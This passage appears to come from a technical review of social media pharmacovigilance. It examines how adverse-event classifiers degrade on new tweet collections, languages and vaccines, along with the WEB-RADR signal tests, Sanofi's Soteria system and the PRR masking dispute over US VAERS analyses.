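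Overfitting is clearest in the event step, which had two parts. One part searched for phrases from MedDRA and official reports, and found 35% of the events in the Epidemico test tweets and 33% in the WEB-RADR tweets. The other part used 124 small statistical models, each trained to recognise one medical term. These found 75% of events in the training tweets, 68% in the Epidemico test tweets and 32% in the WEB-RADR tweets. Testing only on Epidemico tweets would have made the trained models look about twice as good as the phrase search, although they did no better on the independent WEB-RADR tweets.

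The medicines also differed. The WEB-RADR collection covered six, mainly treatments for attention disorders, insomnia and epilepsy. Those six made up only 5.6% of the product mentions tied to adverse events in the Epidemico tweets, where ibuprofen was the most common. Gattepaille and colleagues argue that people who take different medicines have different side effects and may also write about them differently.

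Differences in labelling rules caused some of the apparent mistakes. When people wrote that a medicine made them "loopy" or "doped up", Epidemico's annotators generally coded an altered state of consciousness, while the WEB-RADR annotators chose "Euphoric mood" or "Feeling abnormal". A system that had learned Epidemico's rule was marked wrong twice under WEB-RADR's, once for a false event and once for a missed one.

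The system made 482 false detections on the WEB-RADR tweets, and Gattepaille and colleagues attribute 77 of them to different labelling practices. As a rough estimate from the published error counts, treating those 77 as correct would have raised precision to about 0.48, recovering two thirds of the loss, but would have raised recall only from 0.20 to about 0.26. The labels therefore explain much of the fall in precision, but the system really did miss far more events than before.

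Four of the ten most common terms in the WEB-RADR collection, including "Adverse event", never appeared in the training labels. These four terms made up 148 of the 1,396 adverse events. Leaving them out would raise the trained models' recall from 0.32 to at most 0.36, far below 0.68.

The last cause Gattepaille and colleagues suggest is prevalence, which they illustrate with the filter Epidemico had developed earlier. In the filter's original published test, 25% of tweets contained an adverse event, and the filter had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.92. In the WEB-RADR data, 1.8% of tweets contained one, and precision was 0.37 and recall 0.63. Gattepaille and colleagues say the lower prevalence could explain the fall in precision.

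The difference in prevalence alone would have lowered precision much further. The original scores imply that the filter wrongly flagged about 31% of tweets without an adverse event. At that rate, its precision on the WEB-RADR tweets would have been 0.05. Its actual precision was 0.37 because it wrongly flagged only about 2% of the WEB-RADR tweets without an adverse event, so these must have been much easier to reject. Because the false-positive rates differ so much, neither test shows what the filter's precision would be on a live feed.

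### A neural network on two new sets of tweets

Yu and Vydiswaran repeated the exercise two years later with a more modern model, which combined BERT, an early language model, with a recurrent network and a list of 4,888 drug names. The model only had to decide whether a tweet mentioned an adverse event. They trained it on 20,098 of the SMM4H tweets about medicines, validated it on another 4,602, and tested it on two outside datasets, the SMM4H competition's official test set and the WEB-RADR tweets.

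The last column of the table is a calculation, not a published result. It shows what the F1 score would have been if only prevalence had changed, assuming that mentions were as common in the validation tweets as in the training tweets.

| Test | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if only prevalence had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 9.6% | 0.589 | 0.676 | 0.629 | – |
| SMM4H test | 4.1% | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
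| WEB-RADR | 1.9% | 0.334 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.32 |

The model found a smaller share of the true mentions in both new sets, which lower prevalence can't explain. It also wrongly flagged a smaller share of the other tweets, about 2% in the WEB-RADR set compared with 5% in validation. It was therefore less likely to flag a tweet, whether or not the tweet contained a true mention. It is a coincidence that lower prevalence alone could account for the whole fall in F1. A team that saw only the F1 scores might blame prevalence and raise the threshold for flagging a tweet, which would lose even more mentions.

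Most of the loss in recall had already occurred on the SMM4H test, even though its tweets came from the same organisers. The further drop to 0.479 could be due to chance, because the SMM4H test contained only 194 mentions. The earlier loss means that validation scores in general may overstate how well a model does, even on new posts from a familiar source.

Yu and Vydiswaran partly blame their list of drug names for the fall in scores. In the SMM4H test set, 129 of 4,759 tweets contained no name from the list, compared with 25,646 of 34,369 (75%) in the WEB-RADR set. The model would have tended to treat tweets without a listed name as irrelevant. The 75% is strange because Dietrich and colleagues, who built the WEB-RADR set, found its tweets by searching for medicines. The list came mainly from an American website, so it may have lacked foreign brand names and misspellings, but these are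 unlikely to account for three quarters of the tweets. The name matching may also have been faulty. If so, part of the fall has little to do with how well the model read the tweets.

The older system did better on this task. When Gattepaille and colleagues counted a tweet as flagged if their system detected any adverse event in it, the system scored 0.71 on its own test tweets and 0.50 on the WEB-RADR tweets, compared with 0.394 for the neural network. The older system was trained on nearly five times as many tweets, which may have mattered more than the type of model.

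### Test sets that disappear

The two WEB-RADR scores are not strictly comparable, because Yu and Vydiswaran could retrieve only 59.8% of the tweets. If tweets disappear at random, the smaller test set makes the score less certain but does not bias it. It is somewhat reassuring that similar shares of tweets with and without an adverse event survived (61% and 60%). But the mix of adverse events may still have changed. If people are more likely to delete posts about embarrassing symptoms or drug misuse, the remaining tweets will describe other problems more often, and a model's score may rise or fall for that reason alone.

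The tweets are also old. Dietrich and colleagues drew them from a pool of 5.6 million that began in March 2012, when tweets were limited to 140 characters. Twitter doubled the limit in 2017, so even a complete collection would not test a model on tweets of the length people write now.

A competition with hidden labels avoids the first problem if the organisers keep the text of the posts and give every team the same ones, though the posts still become dated.

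### What newer models might change

No one appears to have published a repeat of either study with a large language model, so the two studies can't show how far a 2026 model's score would fall.

Unfamiliar vocabulary would very probably reduce a current model's accuracy less, because it was trained on far more informal English than either system. It would not need a separate example of every symptom. But it would still need to be told whether a particular monitoring team codes "loopy" as euphoria. False alarms could also remain a problem where side effects are rarely mentioned.

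Newer evidence on changing platforms comes from a different task, finding posts in which people gave their exact age. In the 2024 SMM4H competition, Xu and colleagues gave teams 8,800 labelled tweets for training, 100,000 unlabelled Reddit posts, and a smaller labelled set from both platforms for checking their progress. The test had 2,200 tweets and 6,000 Reddit posts. The organisers' RoBERTa-Large model scored 0.900, and the winning team scored 0.970 with a fine-tuned large language model, Qwen-72B-Chat. That team had several models label the Reddit posts and trained on the results.

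The same method might help extend monitoring to a new platform without paying people to label thousands of posts. It would be less reliable for side effects than for ages, because a symptom description is more open to interpretation than "I'm 34". The models may agree on the wrong label for a symptom described in slang, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake.

### Other languages

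A monitor can handle a new language by translating the posts into English, by translating training posts into the new language, or by using a model trained on many languages in the hope that what it learned in one carries over to another. All three methods have been slow to match performance on English posts.

*Overview of #SMM4H 2024* (Raithel, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition on German, French and Japanese posts about medicines. Systems had to mark medicines, disorders (any illness or symptom) and body functions, then identify what each medicine had caused or treated. The posts came from a larger collection introduced in *A Dataset for Pharmacovigilance in German, French, and Japanese* (2024). The table gives F1 scores for exact matches.

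| | German | French | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training documents | 70 | 4 | 392 |
| Test documents | 25 | 96 | 118 |
| Disorders, organisers' system | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Disorders, team Yseop | – | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Disorders, team HBUT | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Links, organisers' system | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The organisers' system marked disorders in French using the model they had fine-tuned on Japanese, without further training. It scored half as high as in Japanese, which is poor but means that a model can learn something about French symptoms from Japanese examples.

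Team HBUT prompted GLM-3-Turbo, a large language model, without fine-tuning it. Its scores varied much less between languages, and it did best in French, which had almost no training data. So prompting may be the better choice for a language with few labelled posts, even if fine-tuning works better where there are hundreds.

No team beat the organisers' system overall, and every system did poorly at linking medicines to disorders. Missed phrases explain only part of the poor linking. In German, the organisers' system found 65% of medicines and 52% of disorders, so it should have found both the medicine and the disorder for about a third of the links, but it got only 11% of the links right.

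Some of the errors would matter little to a safety officer. When the prompt was in English, a language model sometimes named the right symptom in English instead of the post's language, and the scoring program marked it wrong because those words weren't in the post. Other answers gave the wrong position for a phrase or linked phrases that didn't exist. A current model would make fewer of these mistakes, and software can catch many of the rest.

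The French scores are also weaker evidence about French patients' posts than they seem. Raithel and colleagues found no French forum that would let them use its posts, so they translated posts from a German one. The translations keep what the German patients said but lack the slang and spelling mistakes of posts written by French patients. The Japanese training posts came from X and the test posts from a patient forum, so that score also reflects a change of platform. It was still the highest of the three, probably because Japanese had the most training documents.

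Forum posts can be long, so the organisers' system processed each one in pieces of up to 512 tokens. Consecutive pieces overlapped by 64 tokens, so that a symptom at the end of one piece would also appear at the start of the next.

Later competitions returned to the easier task of classifying whole posts. The 2025 competition covered English, French, German and Russian, and Caron scored a macro F1 (an average of several F1 scores) of 0.633. The 2026 competition added Mandarin, Japanese and Farsi, and teams had no training posts in Farsi. In *Vinland_Vector at #SMM4H-HeaRD 2026*, Das, Aich and Chowdhury (2026) report a macro F1 of 0.609, compared with a median of 0.580 among all teams. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large, the multilingual model Caron had used, and added translated posts to their training data.

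The languages and test posts had changed by 2026, so the slightly lower score that year doesn't mean that systems got worse. A single average across languages also can't show how well a system performed on Farsi posts. A system that scored 0.70 in six languages and 0.06 in Farsi would still average 0.61. A health agency that wanted to monitor Farsi posts would need the separate Farsi score.

All of these multilingual tests concern medicines. Caron's 0.951 on English posts about shingles vaccines came from separately trained models and a collection with far more positive posts, so the gap between 0.951 and 0.633 doesn't measure how much adding languages lowers scores.

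### From one vaccine to another

The vaccine studies described so far cover three main collections: tweets mostly about flu shots, tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and Reddit posts about shingles vaccines. The researchers trained and tested each model on posts from the same collection, so the high scores (0.91, 0.93 and 0.95) don't show whether a model trained on posts about one vaccine would work on posts about another.

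A model trained on one vaccine should transfer fairly well to another for common complaints, since sore arms, fevers and tiredness follow all three vaccines and people probably describe them in similar words. The less common problems differ more. Training data about flu shots would contain little about myocarditis or "second dose", and its annotators never had to deal with a news story as big as the AstraZeneca clots.

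Differences in labelling rules could cause as much trouble as differences in symptoms. Caron describes the shingles task as covering vaccine failures as well as adverse events. If the labels treated both as positive, a model trained on them might flag "boosted twice and still caught covid", which a COVID-19 team might not want to count.

Researchers could test this by training a model on each of the three collections and running each model on all three, which would give nine scores. The scores would need careful interpretation because the collections differ in more than the vaccine. The flu and COVID-19 collections both come from Twitter but are from different years. The shingles collection also differs from both in platform and post length. Adding a few hundred Reddit posts about COVID-19 vaccines would help separate the effect of the vaccine from that of the platform.

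### From medicines to vaccines

Many more labelled posts exist for medicines than for vaccines, so it would be useful if a model trained on medicine posts also worked on vaccine posts. The WEB-RADR result is discouraging because the system's performance did not transfer even from one group of medicines to another.

People write about vaccines differently from most medicines. They take many medicines every day and write about stopping, switching or raising the dose, while a vaccination is a single event that the writer may not mention again. Posts about medicines also often discuss misuse and drugs that don't work. In the WEB-RADR tweets, Gattepaille and colleagues' system sometimes assigned the term "Pain" when the right term was "Injection site pain". That error is minor for most medicines, but a vaccine monitor that made it would count sore arms together with headaches and back pain that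 people had described only as pain.

The Epidemico tweets could have provided a direct test of whether scores hold for a vaccine. The human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine was among the most common products in them, with 3.1% of the adverse events, or roughly 1,160. But the external validation used the WEB-RADR collection, which contains no vaccines, so it couldn't measure how well the system handled them. Someone with access to the Epidemico data could train a model without the HPV tweets, test it on them, and then measure how much the score improves when a few hundred are added back to the training set. Few people could do this, because the data are proprietary.

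More recent competitions haven't filled the gap. *Overview of the 11th Social Media Mining for Health (#SMM4H)* (Lopez-Garcia, Acitores Cortina and colleagues, 2026) lists adverse drug events and flu vaccine effectiveness among the subjects of that year's eight tasks. A model that can tell whether a flu shot worked for someone has learned to recognise vaccinated people, which is part of extracting vaccine side effects, but it hasn't learned to recognise the side effects themselves.

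Gattepaille and colleagues suspect that a single system for every medicine and every event may not be feasible, and that systems built for narrower questions are more likely to work. Vaccine monitoring is narrower in that it involves few products, but it still has to cover any symptom a person might have.

### A minimum test for a new vaccine

A team that wants to use an existing system for a new vaccine could run the following test in the first weeks of the campaign.

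1. Freeze the system, including its prompt and its threshold for flagging a post, before anyone looks at the test posts.
2. Collect fresh posts from the platforms and in the languages that the team will monitor, and keep the text securely so that later versions can take the same test.
3. Draw the main sample at random, so that mentions are as rare as they are in the real feed.
4. Have two people label each post under the monitoring team's own rules, without seeing the system's answers or each other's.
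5. Report precision, recall and the number of true mentions separately for each platform, language and common symptom.
6. Run a simple dictionary search on the same posts for comparison.

The third step requires labelling many posts. Measuring a recall of about 0.90 to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 true mentions. A team would have to label about 9,700 posts to find that many if 1.45% of posts are mentions, as in the cleaned Australian tweets, or 70,000 if 1 in 500 are. Each language or platform that needs its own score needs its own sample of this size. A team can reduce the work by labelling every post that the system flags and only a random sample of the others, but this makes the recall estimate less certain.

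Separate results for each symptom matter because an average can hide near-total failure on one symptom. On the WEB-RADR tweets, Gattepaille and colleagues' system found 55% of fatigue mentions but 4% of those coded "Feeling abnormal". Rare, serious events need an extra, separately scored sample of targeted posts, because adding those posts to the main sample would make mentions look more common than they are.

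If the score is much lower than the published one, the team should find out why before retraining. It can recalculate the expected precision at the new prevalence, relabel about a hundred of the apparent errors under the original rules, and compare recall on short and long posts. Retraining takes weeks, and that work would be wasted if the score were lower only because the new labels used a different definition of an adverse event.

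A good test result also holds only for a limited time. Most posts from the first weeks of a campaign are written by the people eligible first, such as health workers or older people, and before any safety scare. The team would need to repeat at least a small version of the test when the vaccine reaches a new age group, a platform changes its rules, or a side effect gets into the news.

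## Whether counts of posts reveal real safety problems

Twenty posts about fainting after a vaccine mean little without a comparison. Posts don't provide the most natural one, the number of cases per million doses, so monitors usually check whether a problem makes up a larger share of the mentions for one vaccine than for others. Statisticians call this disproportionality.

### The proportional reporting ratio

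The simplest measure of disproportionality is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Fung (2026), in *When statistical models fail*, describes how it compares two shares: the share of one product's reports that involve a given event, and the same share for all other products. Applied to posts, the formula is:

PRR = (mentions of X for vaccine A / all mentions for vaccine A) ÷ (mentions of X for other vaccines / all mentions for other vaccines)

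In an invented example, event X accounts for 20 of 1,000 adverse event mentions for vaccine A (2%) and 100 of 10,000 for other vaccines (1%), so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 2. The PRR would be 1 if X made up the same share of mentions for vaccine A as for the others. Monitors often investigate when the ratio is at least 2 and there are enough cases to make chance an unlikely explanation. Here the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 3.2. If vaccine A had only 100 mentions, 2 of them about X, the PRR would still be 2, but the interval would run from 0.5 to 8.

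The next table shows what misreading and news can do to the ratio.

| Situation | X for vaccine A | X for other vaccines | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads every mention correctly | 20 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 2.0 |
| It misreads a further 1% of mentions as X | 30 of 1,000 | 200 of 10,000 | 1.5 |
| It misreads a further 5% as X | 70 of 1,000 | 600 of 10,000 | 1.2 |
| No true excess | 10 of 1,000 | 100 of 10,000 | 1.0 |
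| No true excess, but news adds 40 false mentions | 50 of 1,040 | 100 of 10,000 | 4.8 |

If the AI wrongly finds X equally often for all vaccines, the ratio moves towards 1, because the errors add the same number of percentage points to both shares. For example, if X really makes up 2% of mentions for vaccine A and 1% for the others, an error in one mention out of a hundred lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.5, which would be missed with a threshold of 2. The distortion is greater for rarer events. If the real shares were 0.2% and 0.1%, the same 1% error would lower the ratio to 1.09.

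News coverage has the opposite effect because a story usually names one vaccine. It can raise the ratio from 1 to almost 5 even when no one's health has changed. A statistical test would not prevent this false alarm, because 40 extra mentions are far more than chance would produce.

A false alarm is easier to correct than a missed problem, because someone who sees a ratio of 5 can read the posts behind it, but nobody reads the posts behind a ratio of 1.5, which is too low to raise an alarm. They might find, for example, that 40 of the 50 posts behind the high ratio share the same article.

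### Why posts give no rate per dose

Dividing the number of posts about an event by the number of vaccine doses given, which health agencies sometimes know, shows how often people post about the event, not how often it happens. Suppose 20 people post about an event after 10 million doses, or 2 per million. The true rate is 10 per million if 1 in 5 people with the event posts about it, but 400 per million if only 1 in 200 does.

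The PRR doesn't need a dose count because it uses all the other complaints as its denominator, but this makes the ratio depend on how many other complaints a vaccine causes. If vaccine A also caused very sore arms, adding 1,000 mentions, event X would fall from 20 of 1,000 mentions to 20 of 2,000. The PRR would drop from 2 to 1, although the risk of X had not changed. A gentler vaccine with the same 20 mentions of X but half as many complaints in total would have 20 of 500, and a PRR of 4. If a vaccine doubled the risk of every event on the list, all the ratios would be 1.

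Vaccines differ a lot in how often they cause a fever or a sore arm, so counting these common complaints in the denominator can substantially change the ratio. A monitor can leave them out, but the ratio then depends on which complaints it excludes.

### The WEB-RADR test

In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection* (2018), Caster, Dietrich and colleagues tested whether these methods can find real problems in posts. Their study, part of WEB-RADR, covered 75 medicines. They collected Twitter and Facebook posts from March 2012 to March 2015 and used software to extract the medicines and events. They then ran the same calculations on the posts and on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of official reports.

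They scored the results against two lists of problems that had turned out to be worth investigating. One contained 200 validated safety signals from the WEB-RADR project, for which they had 4.3 million posts. The other, by Harpaz and colleagues, contained 62 changes that the FDA had made to product labels, for which they had 2.0 million posts. They tried a simple count of posts, the PRR, and the Information Component, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of reports and the number expected if medicine and event were unrelated.

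The table gives the range over all the methods for predictive performance, and the best result for early detection.

| | 200 WEB-RADR signals | 62 label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, Twitter and Facebook | 0.47–0.53 | 0.48–0.53 |
| Area under the curve, VigiBase | 0.64–0.69 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Found early in Twitter and Facebook | 31 (16%) | 4 (6%) |
| Found early in VigiBase | 66 (33%) | 17 (27%) |

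The area under the curve is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real problem above a randomly chosen medicine-event pair with no known problem. Random ranking would give 0.5, so the methods had no measurable ability to pick out real problems from posts.

This makes even the 16% doubtful. A method that flags pairs at random will flag some real problems before anyone else does, along with many false alarms. With an area of about 0.5, there is no reason to think the 31 early finds were due to anything but chance.

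VigiBase performed better, but still not well. It may also have had an advantage, because it is a database of official reports, and companies and regulators find many safety signals in such reports.

### How much the crude text matching matters

Golder and colleagues object that WEB-RADR extracted its events mostly by matching strings of text. This objection is serious because, if the software often recorded events that nobody had, all the PRRs would have moved towards 1 and real problems would have become indistinguishable from the rest. Missed events would have made the counts smaller and the ratios less certain. The project's later system, by Gattepaille and colleagues, found only a fifth of the adverse events in independent tweets, so extraction could have been much better.

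Better extraction can only recover what people have posted, though. Label changes and validated signals often concern serious events. In the comparison by Duh and colleagues, these events made up a far smaller share of patients' reviews than of official reports, so even perfect extraction would find few posts about them.

No one appears to have rerun the test with a modern language model. Anyone who still has the posts could do so at a fairly low cost compared with the original project, and the result would show which of the two explanations is right. If the area under the curve stayed near 0.5, the problem would lie in the posts, whereas a rise to the level of VigiBase would show that Golder and colleagues were right.

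The test also covered medicines in general, not vaccines specifically. Vaccine monitoring might be easier, because millions of people receive the same product within a few weeks and monitors can check for a short list of expected problems. It might also be harder, because few medicines attract as much news as a new vaccine. The poor result justifies demanding evidence from anyone who proposes to monitor vaccines this way, but it doesn't show that such monitoring is bound to fail.

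Caster and colleagues concluded that monitoring of this kind "cannot be recommended at the expense of other pharmacovigilance activities", which leaves room for it where it takes nothing away from other work. The project published its broader recommendations in 2019. In their table of results, Golder and colleagues classify that publication too as finding that posts neither revealed problems earlier nor were of value.

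### Sanofi's Soteria

The most ambitious system for vaccine posts is Soteria, the one that Sanofi built on a commercial feed covering 190 countries and 61 languages. Daluwatte and colleagues describe how it turned a week of posts into counts:

1. A translation program converted each sentence into English. Sanofi used Amazon's service for most posts and an open-source program, Helsinki-NLP, for tweets, because Twitter's rules did not allow Sanofi to send them to another company.
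2. PubmedBERT, a fairly small language model trained on medical articles, marked the words that named an adverse event.
3. Software compared those words with MedDRA terms and their synonyms from other medical vocabularies, and accepted close matches in spelling.
4. It then looked for a vaccine brand, and for words about children or pregnancy, in the same text.
5. Finally it calculated weekly or monthly counts, the share of each event among all events, and the ratio of that share to the share in the previous period.

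The last of these compares a vaccine with itself at an earlier date, so it is not a PRR. It can detect a change, but it can't show that a problem is more common with one vaccine than with another. News coverage would also affect it immediately.

Sanofi's team trained and tested the model on two public collections, one of sentences from medical case reports and the other of patients' reviews of psychiatric medicines. Its precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.82 were measured on these collections, not on vaccine posts. Case reports use very different language from tweets about a sore arm, and neither collection had been machine-translated.

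Adverse events were also much more common in the case report collection than on the live feed. About a fifth of the sentences in the collection (4,271 of 20,896) contained one. If the test set was similar, the published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged about 7% of the other sentences. On the live feed in 2021, Soteria recorded only one adverse event for every 500 mentions of a vaccine, or 0.2%, so its false alarms must have been far rarer there. Perhaps most posts were easy to reject, or the coding step dropped whatever matched no medical term. Either way, the 0.76 does not show what share of Soteria's counts were right. Daluwatte and colleagues recommend testing the model on labelled collections of social media posts, which were not available when they built it.

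The system covered multiple languages, but most of its evidence came from English-speaking countries. By April 2022 it had recorded more than 15,000 mentions with an adverse event from the United States, about 5,000 from the United Kingdom, about 2,000 each from Italy, France and Australia, and about 1,000 from Japan. A safety problem with a vaccine used mainly in Latin America, for example, would therefore have been hard to detect.

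### Overlapping terms and mixed-up posts

Soteria's lists of common events include "pyrexia" and "hyperthermia" as separate entries, and both are among the four most common events for pregnant women. Pyrexia is the medical word for fever, while hyperthermia strictly means overheating from another cause, as in heatstroke. Vaccination rarely causes heatstroke, so most posts under both terms probably describe fevers.

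Splitting mentions of the same complaint between two terms can hide a real safety problem or create a false one. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 mentions describe a fever, whichever vaccine people had. The software might code 40 of these 60 as hyperthermia for vaccine A but only 20 for other vaccines, perhaps because people in different countries describe a fever differently. The PRR for vaccine A would then be 2 for hyperthermia and 0.5 for pyrexia. Counting at a broader level of MedDRA, which Soteria allowed, avoids this as long as the overlapping terms belong to the same group.

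Another odd entry is "COVID-19", which began to appear as an event for the Sinopharm vaccine in June 2021. Some of those posts may have come from vaccinated people who caught the disease. But a program that looks for medical terms near the name of a COVID-19 vaccine will inevitably find the name of the disease too.

The step that identified children had a similar weakness. It required only that words about children occur with a medical term, so a post by an adult worried about heart inflammation in teenagers could count as a case in a child. For children, the most frequent events in Soteria were carditis and myocarditis, followed by hyperthermia (fever), fatigue and headache. Daluwatte and colleagues say their results for children align with VAERS, but the most common serious events they cite from VAERS were wrong doses, vomiting, fever and headache at ages 5 to 11, and dizziness, fainting,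 nausea, headache and fever at ages 12 to 17. Only fever and headache appear in both sources, and myocarditis, among the most frequent events in Soteria, is missing from the VAERS lists. Public worry about myocarditis in young people explains that difference better than the number of patients does.

In Soteria, thrombosis was the most frequent event for AstraZeneca's vaccine, ahead of fever and headache. If these counts represented patients, clots would have been more common than fevers, so most of the thrombosis posts must have been about the news.

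### Whether Soteria led or followed

Soteria began collecting posts on 12 November 2020, before any mass vaccination, so it could have given an early warning. Daluwatte and colleagues say health authorities had announced the events it observed "shortly before or concurrently". The table lists Soteria's dates beside those of early public announcements.

| Problem | Early public announcement | Start of the trend in Soteria |
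|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis after mRNA vaccines | 9 December 2020: the British medicines regulator warns people with severe allergies | Mid-December 2020 |
| Blood clots after adenovirus vector vaccines | 7 March 2021: Austria suspends doses after a nurse's death | 13 March 2021 |
| Myocarditis after mRNA vaccines | 25 April 2021: Israel's health ministry says it is examining cases | 1 May 2021 |

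Soteria was about a week later in all three cases. Its exact dates in March and May both fall on a Saturday, which suggests that they mark weekly totals and that a trend could have begun a few days earlier or later. That uncertainty is about as large as the gap, so Soteria could have tied but not clearly led.

Myocarditis is the best case for the system. Soteria's trend began more than two weeks before a CDC advisory group's report dated 17 May 2021, so an American monitor who saw the trend on 1 May would have been ahead of that report. But both the monitor and the people who wrote the posts could have read about the Israeli cases in the press a few days before 1 May. Soteria's ratio for myocarditis did not rise until 29 May.

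Counts of posts could hardly have revealed anaphylaxis first, because it usually begins within minutes of the injection, often while the patient is still at the clinic, so staff see it before anyone can post. The British regulator issued its warning a day after the first two reactions. Clots and myocarditis take days to appear, and patients may not realise what is wrong, so posts might be of some use in detecting problems like these.

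Daluwatte and colleagues also describe when events "started to trend" without giving a threshold for a trend, so it is unclear what would have counted as a warning at the time. When they wrote the paper, everyone already knew to look for the events they describe. A safety officer in March 2021 would have seen clots rising among many other terms, and no one can tell how much attention the clots would have received without knowing how many harmless events also rose. Because the team kept only the counts, nobody can check whether any patients wrote about clots before 7 March.

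The system might still have been useful to its owner. A vaccine manufacturer doesn't see all official reports as they arrive, and Daluwatte and colleagues put the delay in the standard systems at two months or more. Learning of a concern a week after a regulator announces it is little improvement, but seeing how complaints develop in different countries could help the company decide what to examine next. Daluwatte and colleagues are careful to describe Soteria's findings as adverse events rather than safety signals, and they suggest that future versions detect signals directly and check them against official reports, insurance claims and medical records.

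### Training on Twitter and VAERS together

Researchers can also train a model on official reports. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by integrating twitter data and VAERS*, started with 1,572 Americans who had tweeted about getting a flu shot between 2011 and 2015. They collected all 41,537 tweets these people posted in the following 60 days. Experts judged that 506 of the people had described an adverse event.

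This design can pick up side effects that people describe over several posts, which a search for single posts misses. The classifier counted a person as having an adverse event if at least one of their tweets described it, so one relevant tweet was not lost among dozens about other things. But many people have a headache or a cold at some point in 60 days, and a longer period will include more of these coincidences.

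The researchers then added 2,500 VAERS reports from 2016 to the training data as examples of adverse events, so that they didn't have to label more tweets. The area under the curve rose from 0.868 to 0.890, and F1 hardly changed (0.695 to 0.698). The reports helped more when there were fewer labelled tweets. They worsened the results of several simpler methods, including a neural network whose area under the curve fell from 0.82 to 0.74, perhaps because adding thousands of positive examples made those methods too likely to classify a tweet as an adverse event.

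These scores measure how well the model recognised people with side effects. Wang and colleagues did not test whether its counts would have revealed a safety problem. Because the model was trained on VAERS reports, it will tend to find the kinds of complaint those reports contain, which makes VAERS less suitable for checking its results.

### Why agreement with VAERS is weak evidence

Most studies that compare vaccine posts with official data examine only whether both contain the same events. Golder and colleagues list four previously discussed studies of COVID-19 vaccine posts. They classify three as finding similar events to the comparison source and one as finding them less often, and they label none of the four "earlier".

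Any system that reads posts reasonably well will produce a list of side effects that resembles the one in VAERS, because sore arms, fever, headache and tiredness follow almost every vaccine. Safety officers already know about these events, so the important test is whether posts and official reports agree about unusual events, which are few in both sources.

Karapetiantz and colleagues suggest that posts can serve as a secondary source to reinforce signals from official reports. That works only if the two sources are independent, but both respond to the same news. In an interview with Undark (2025), the biostatistician Jeffrey Morris pointed out that in 2021 people sent VAERS, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, far more reports of virtually everything than ever before, including sunburn, pregnancy and broken bones. If posts about broken bones had also risen that year, the agreement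 between the two sources would not have confirmed a problem with the vaccines.

The public version of VAERS, which researchers use for these comparisons, has been incomplete. The BMJ's *Is the US’s Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System broken?* found that it contained only the first version of each report, while the agencies kept updates and corrections in a separate internal system. CDC has included follow-up reports since May 2025, but most studies of COVID-19 vaccine posts were done before then.

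### The dispute over the American signal algorithm

Even the safety signals that agencies draw from VAERS may be a poor standard. In September 2026 The BMJ published an investigation by the journalist David Willman into how American officials searched VAERS for signals during the pandemic. *Wiseman Testimony*, evidence that a critic of the agencies gave to a US Senate committee, states that official procedures required the CDC to calculate PRRs while the FDA used a more complex method, empirical Bayesian data mining.

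According to StudyFinds' *FDA Warned COVID Vaccine Safety Tool Was Broken* (2026), a summary of the investigation, CDC did not run its analyses until 2022, more than a year after vaccination began. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) then flagged heart inflammation, facial paralysis and ringing in the ears in each of 13 consecutive weeks, while the FDA's method flagged none of them. Ana Szarfman, an FDA medical officer, had warned of a flaw in the FDA's method and offered an alternative, but her superiors told her to stop sending her analyses.

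The flaw is known as masking, and an invented database of 10,000 reports shows how it works:

| | All reports | Myocarditis reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines | 9,000 | 90 | 1.0% |
| Other vaccines | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Total | 10,000 | 91 | 0.91% |

The PRR compares the first two rows and comes to 10. The FDA's method starts from an expected count, which it takes from the database as a whole:

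expected count = (reports for the vaccine × reports of the event) / all reports = (9,000 × 91) / 10,000 ≈ 82

The observed count is 90, only 1.1 times the expected count. COVID-19 vaccines account for so much of the database that they are compared mostly with themselves. If they make up 90% of all reports, as they roughly did during the pandemic, this ratio cannot exceed 1.11, even if every reported case of myocarditis follows a COVID-19 vaccine.

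The method then pulls the ratio further towards 1, a step called shrinkage. When a database contains only one report of a rare combination, the raw ratio can be enormous, and shrinkage stops it from raising an alarm. Fung argues that the method became far too unlikely to flag anything because it combined shrinkage with a cautious way of averaging and an expected count that rises with the observed count.

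Masking can also affect the PRR. Suppose the 9,000 COVID-19 reports and 90 myocarditis cases are split equally between two brands of mRNA vaccine, so each brand has 45 cases in 4,500 reports. If the comparison group for one brand includes the other, that group has 46 cases in 5,500 reports, and the PRR is 1.2 instead of 10. The choice of comparison group can therefore affect the result more than the choice of formula.

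Fung does not think the PRR performed any better in the episode, because it raised alarms about almost everything. One reason is the number of comparisons. If a monitor tests 1,000 harmless combinations of vaccine and event, and each has a 2.5% chance of looking too frequent by accident, about 25 will raise a false alarm.

The investigation's critics disagree mainly about what it implies. *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers* (vaxopedia.org, 2026) and *Once again, The BMJ, wittingly or unwittingly, reinforces an antivax narrative* (Gorski, 2026) both accuse the journal of helping opponents of vaccination. The vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris takes a middle position in comments collected in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026). She calls masking a recognised statistical problem and says that discouraging scientists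 from testing alternatives would deserve serious scrutiny. But she also notes that other analyses of VAERS, and other safety systems, identified myocarditis during 2021. One method's failure did not mean that the whole system had collapsed, and a PRR above the threshold does not mean that a vaccine caused the event.

Her distinction seems right. The arithmetic shows that the FDA's method could hardly have flagged a problem shared by all the leading COVID-19 vaccines, but not how many of the events that the PRR flagged were real adverse reactions.

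The dispute makes VAERS signals an unreliable standard for testing a social media system. Suppose a system had flagged myocarditis in posts in 2021. The flag would have counted as a false alarm under the FDA's method, even though myocarditis is an established adverse reaction to mRNA vaccines. It would have counted as correct under the PRR, but so would many flags for events that the vaccines may not cause.

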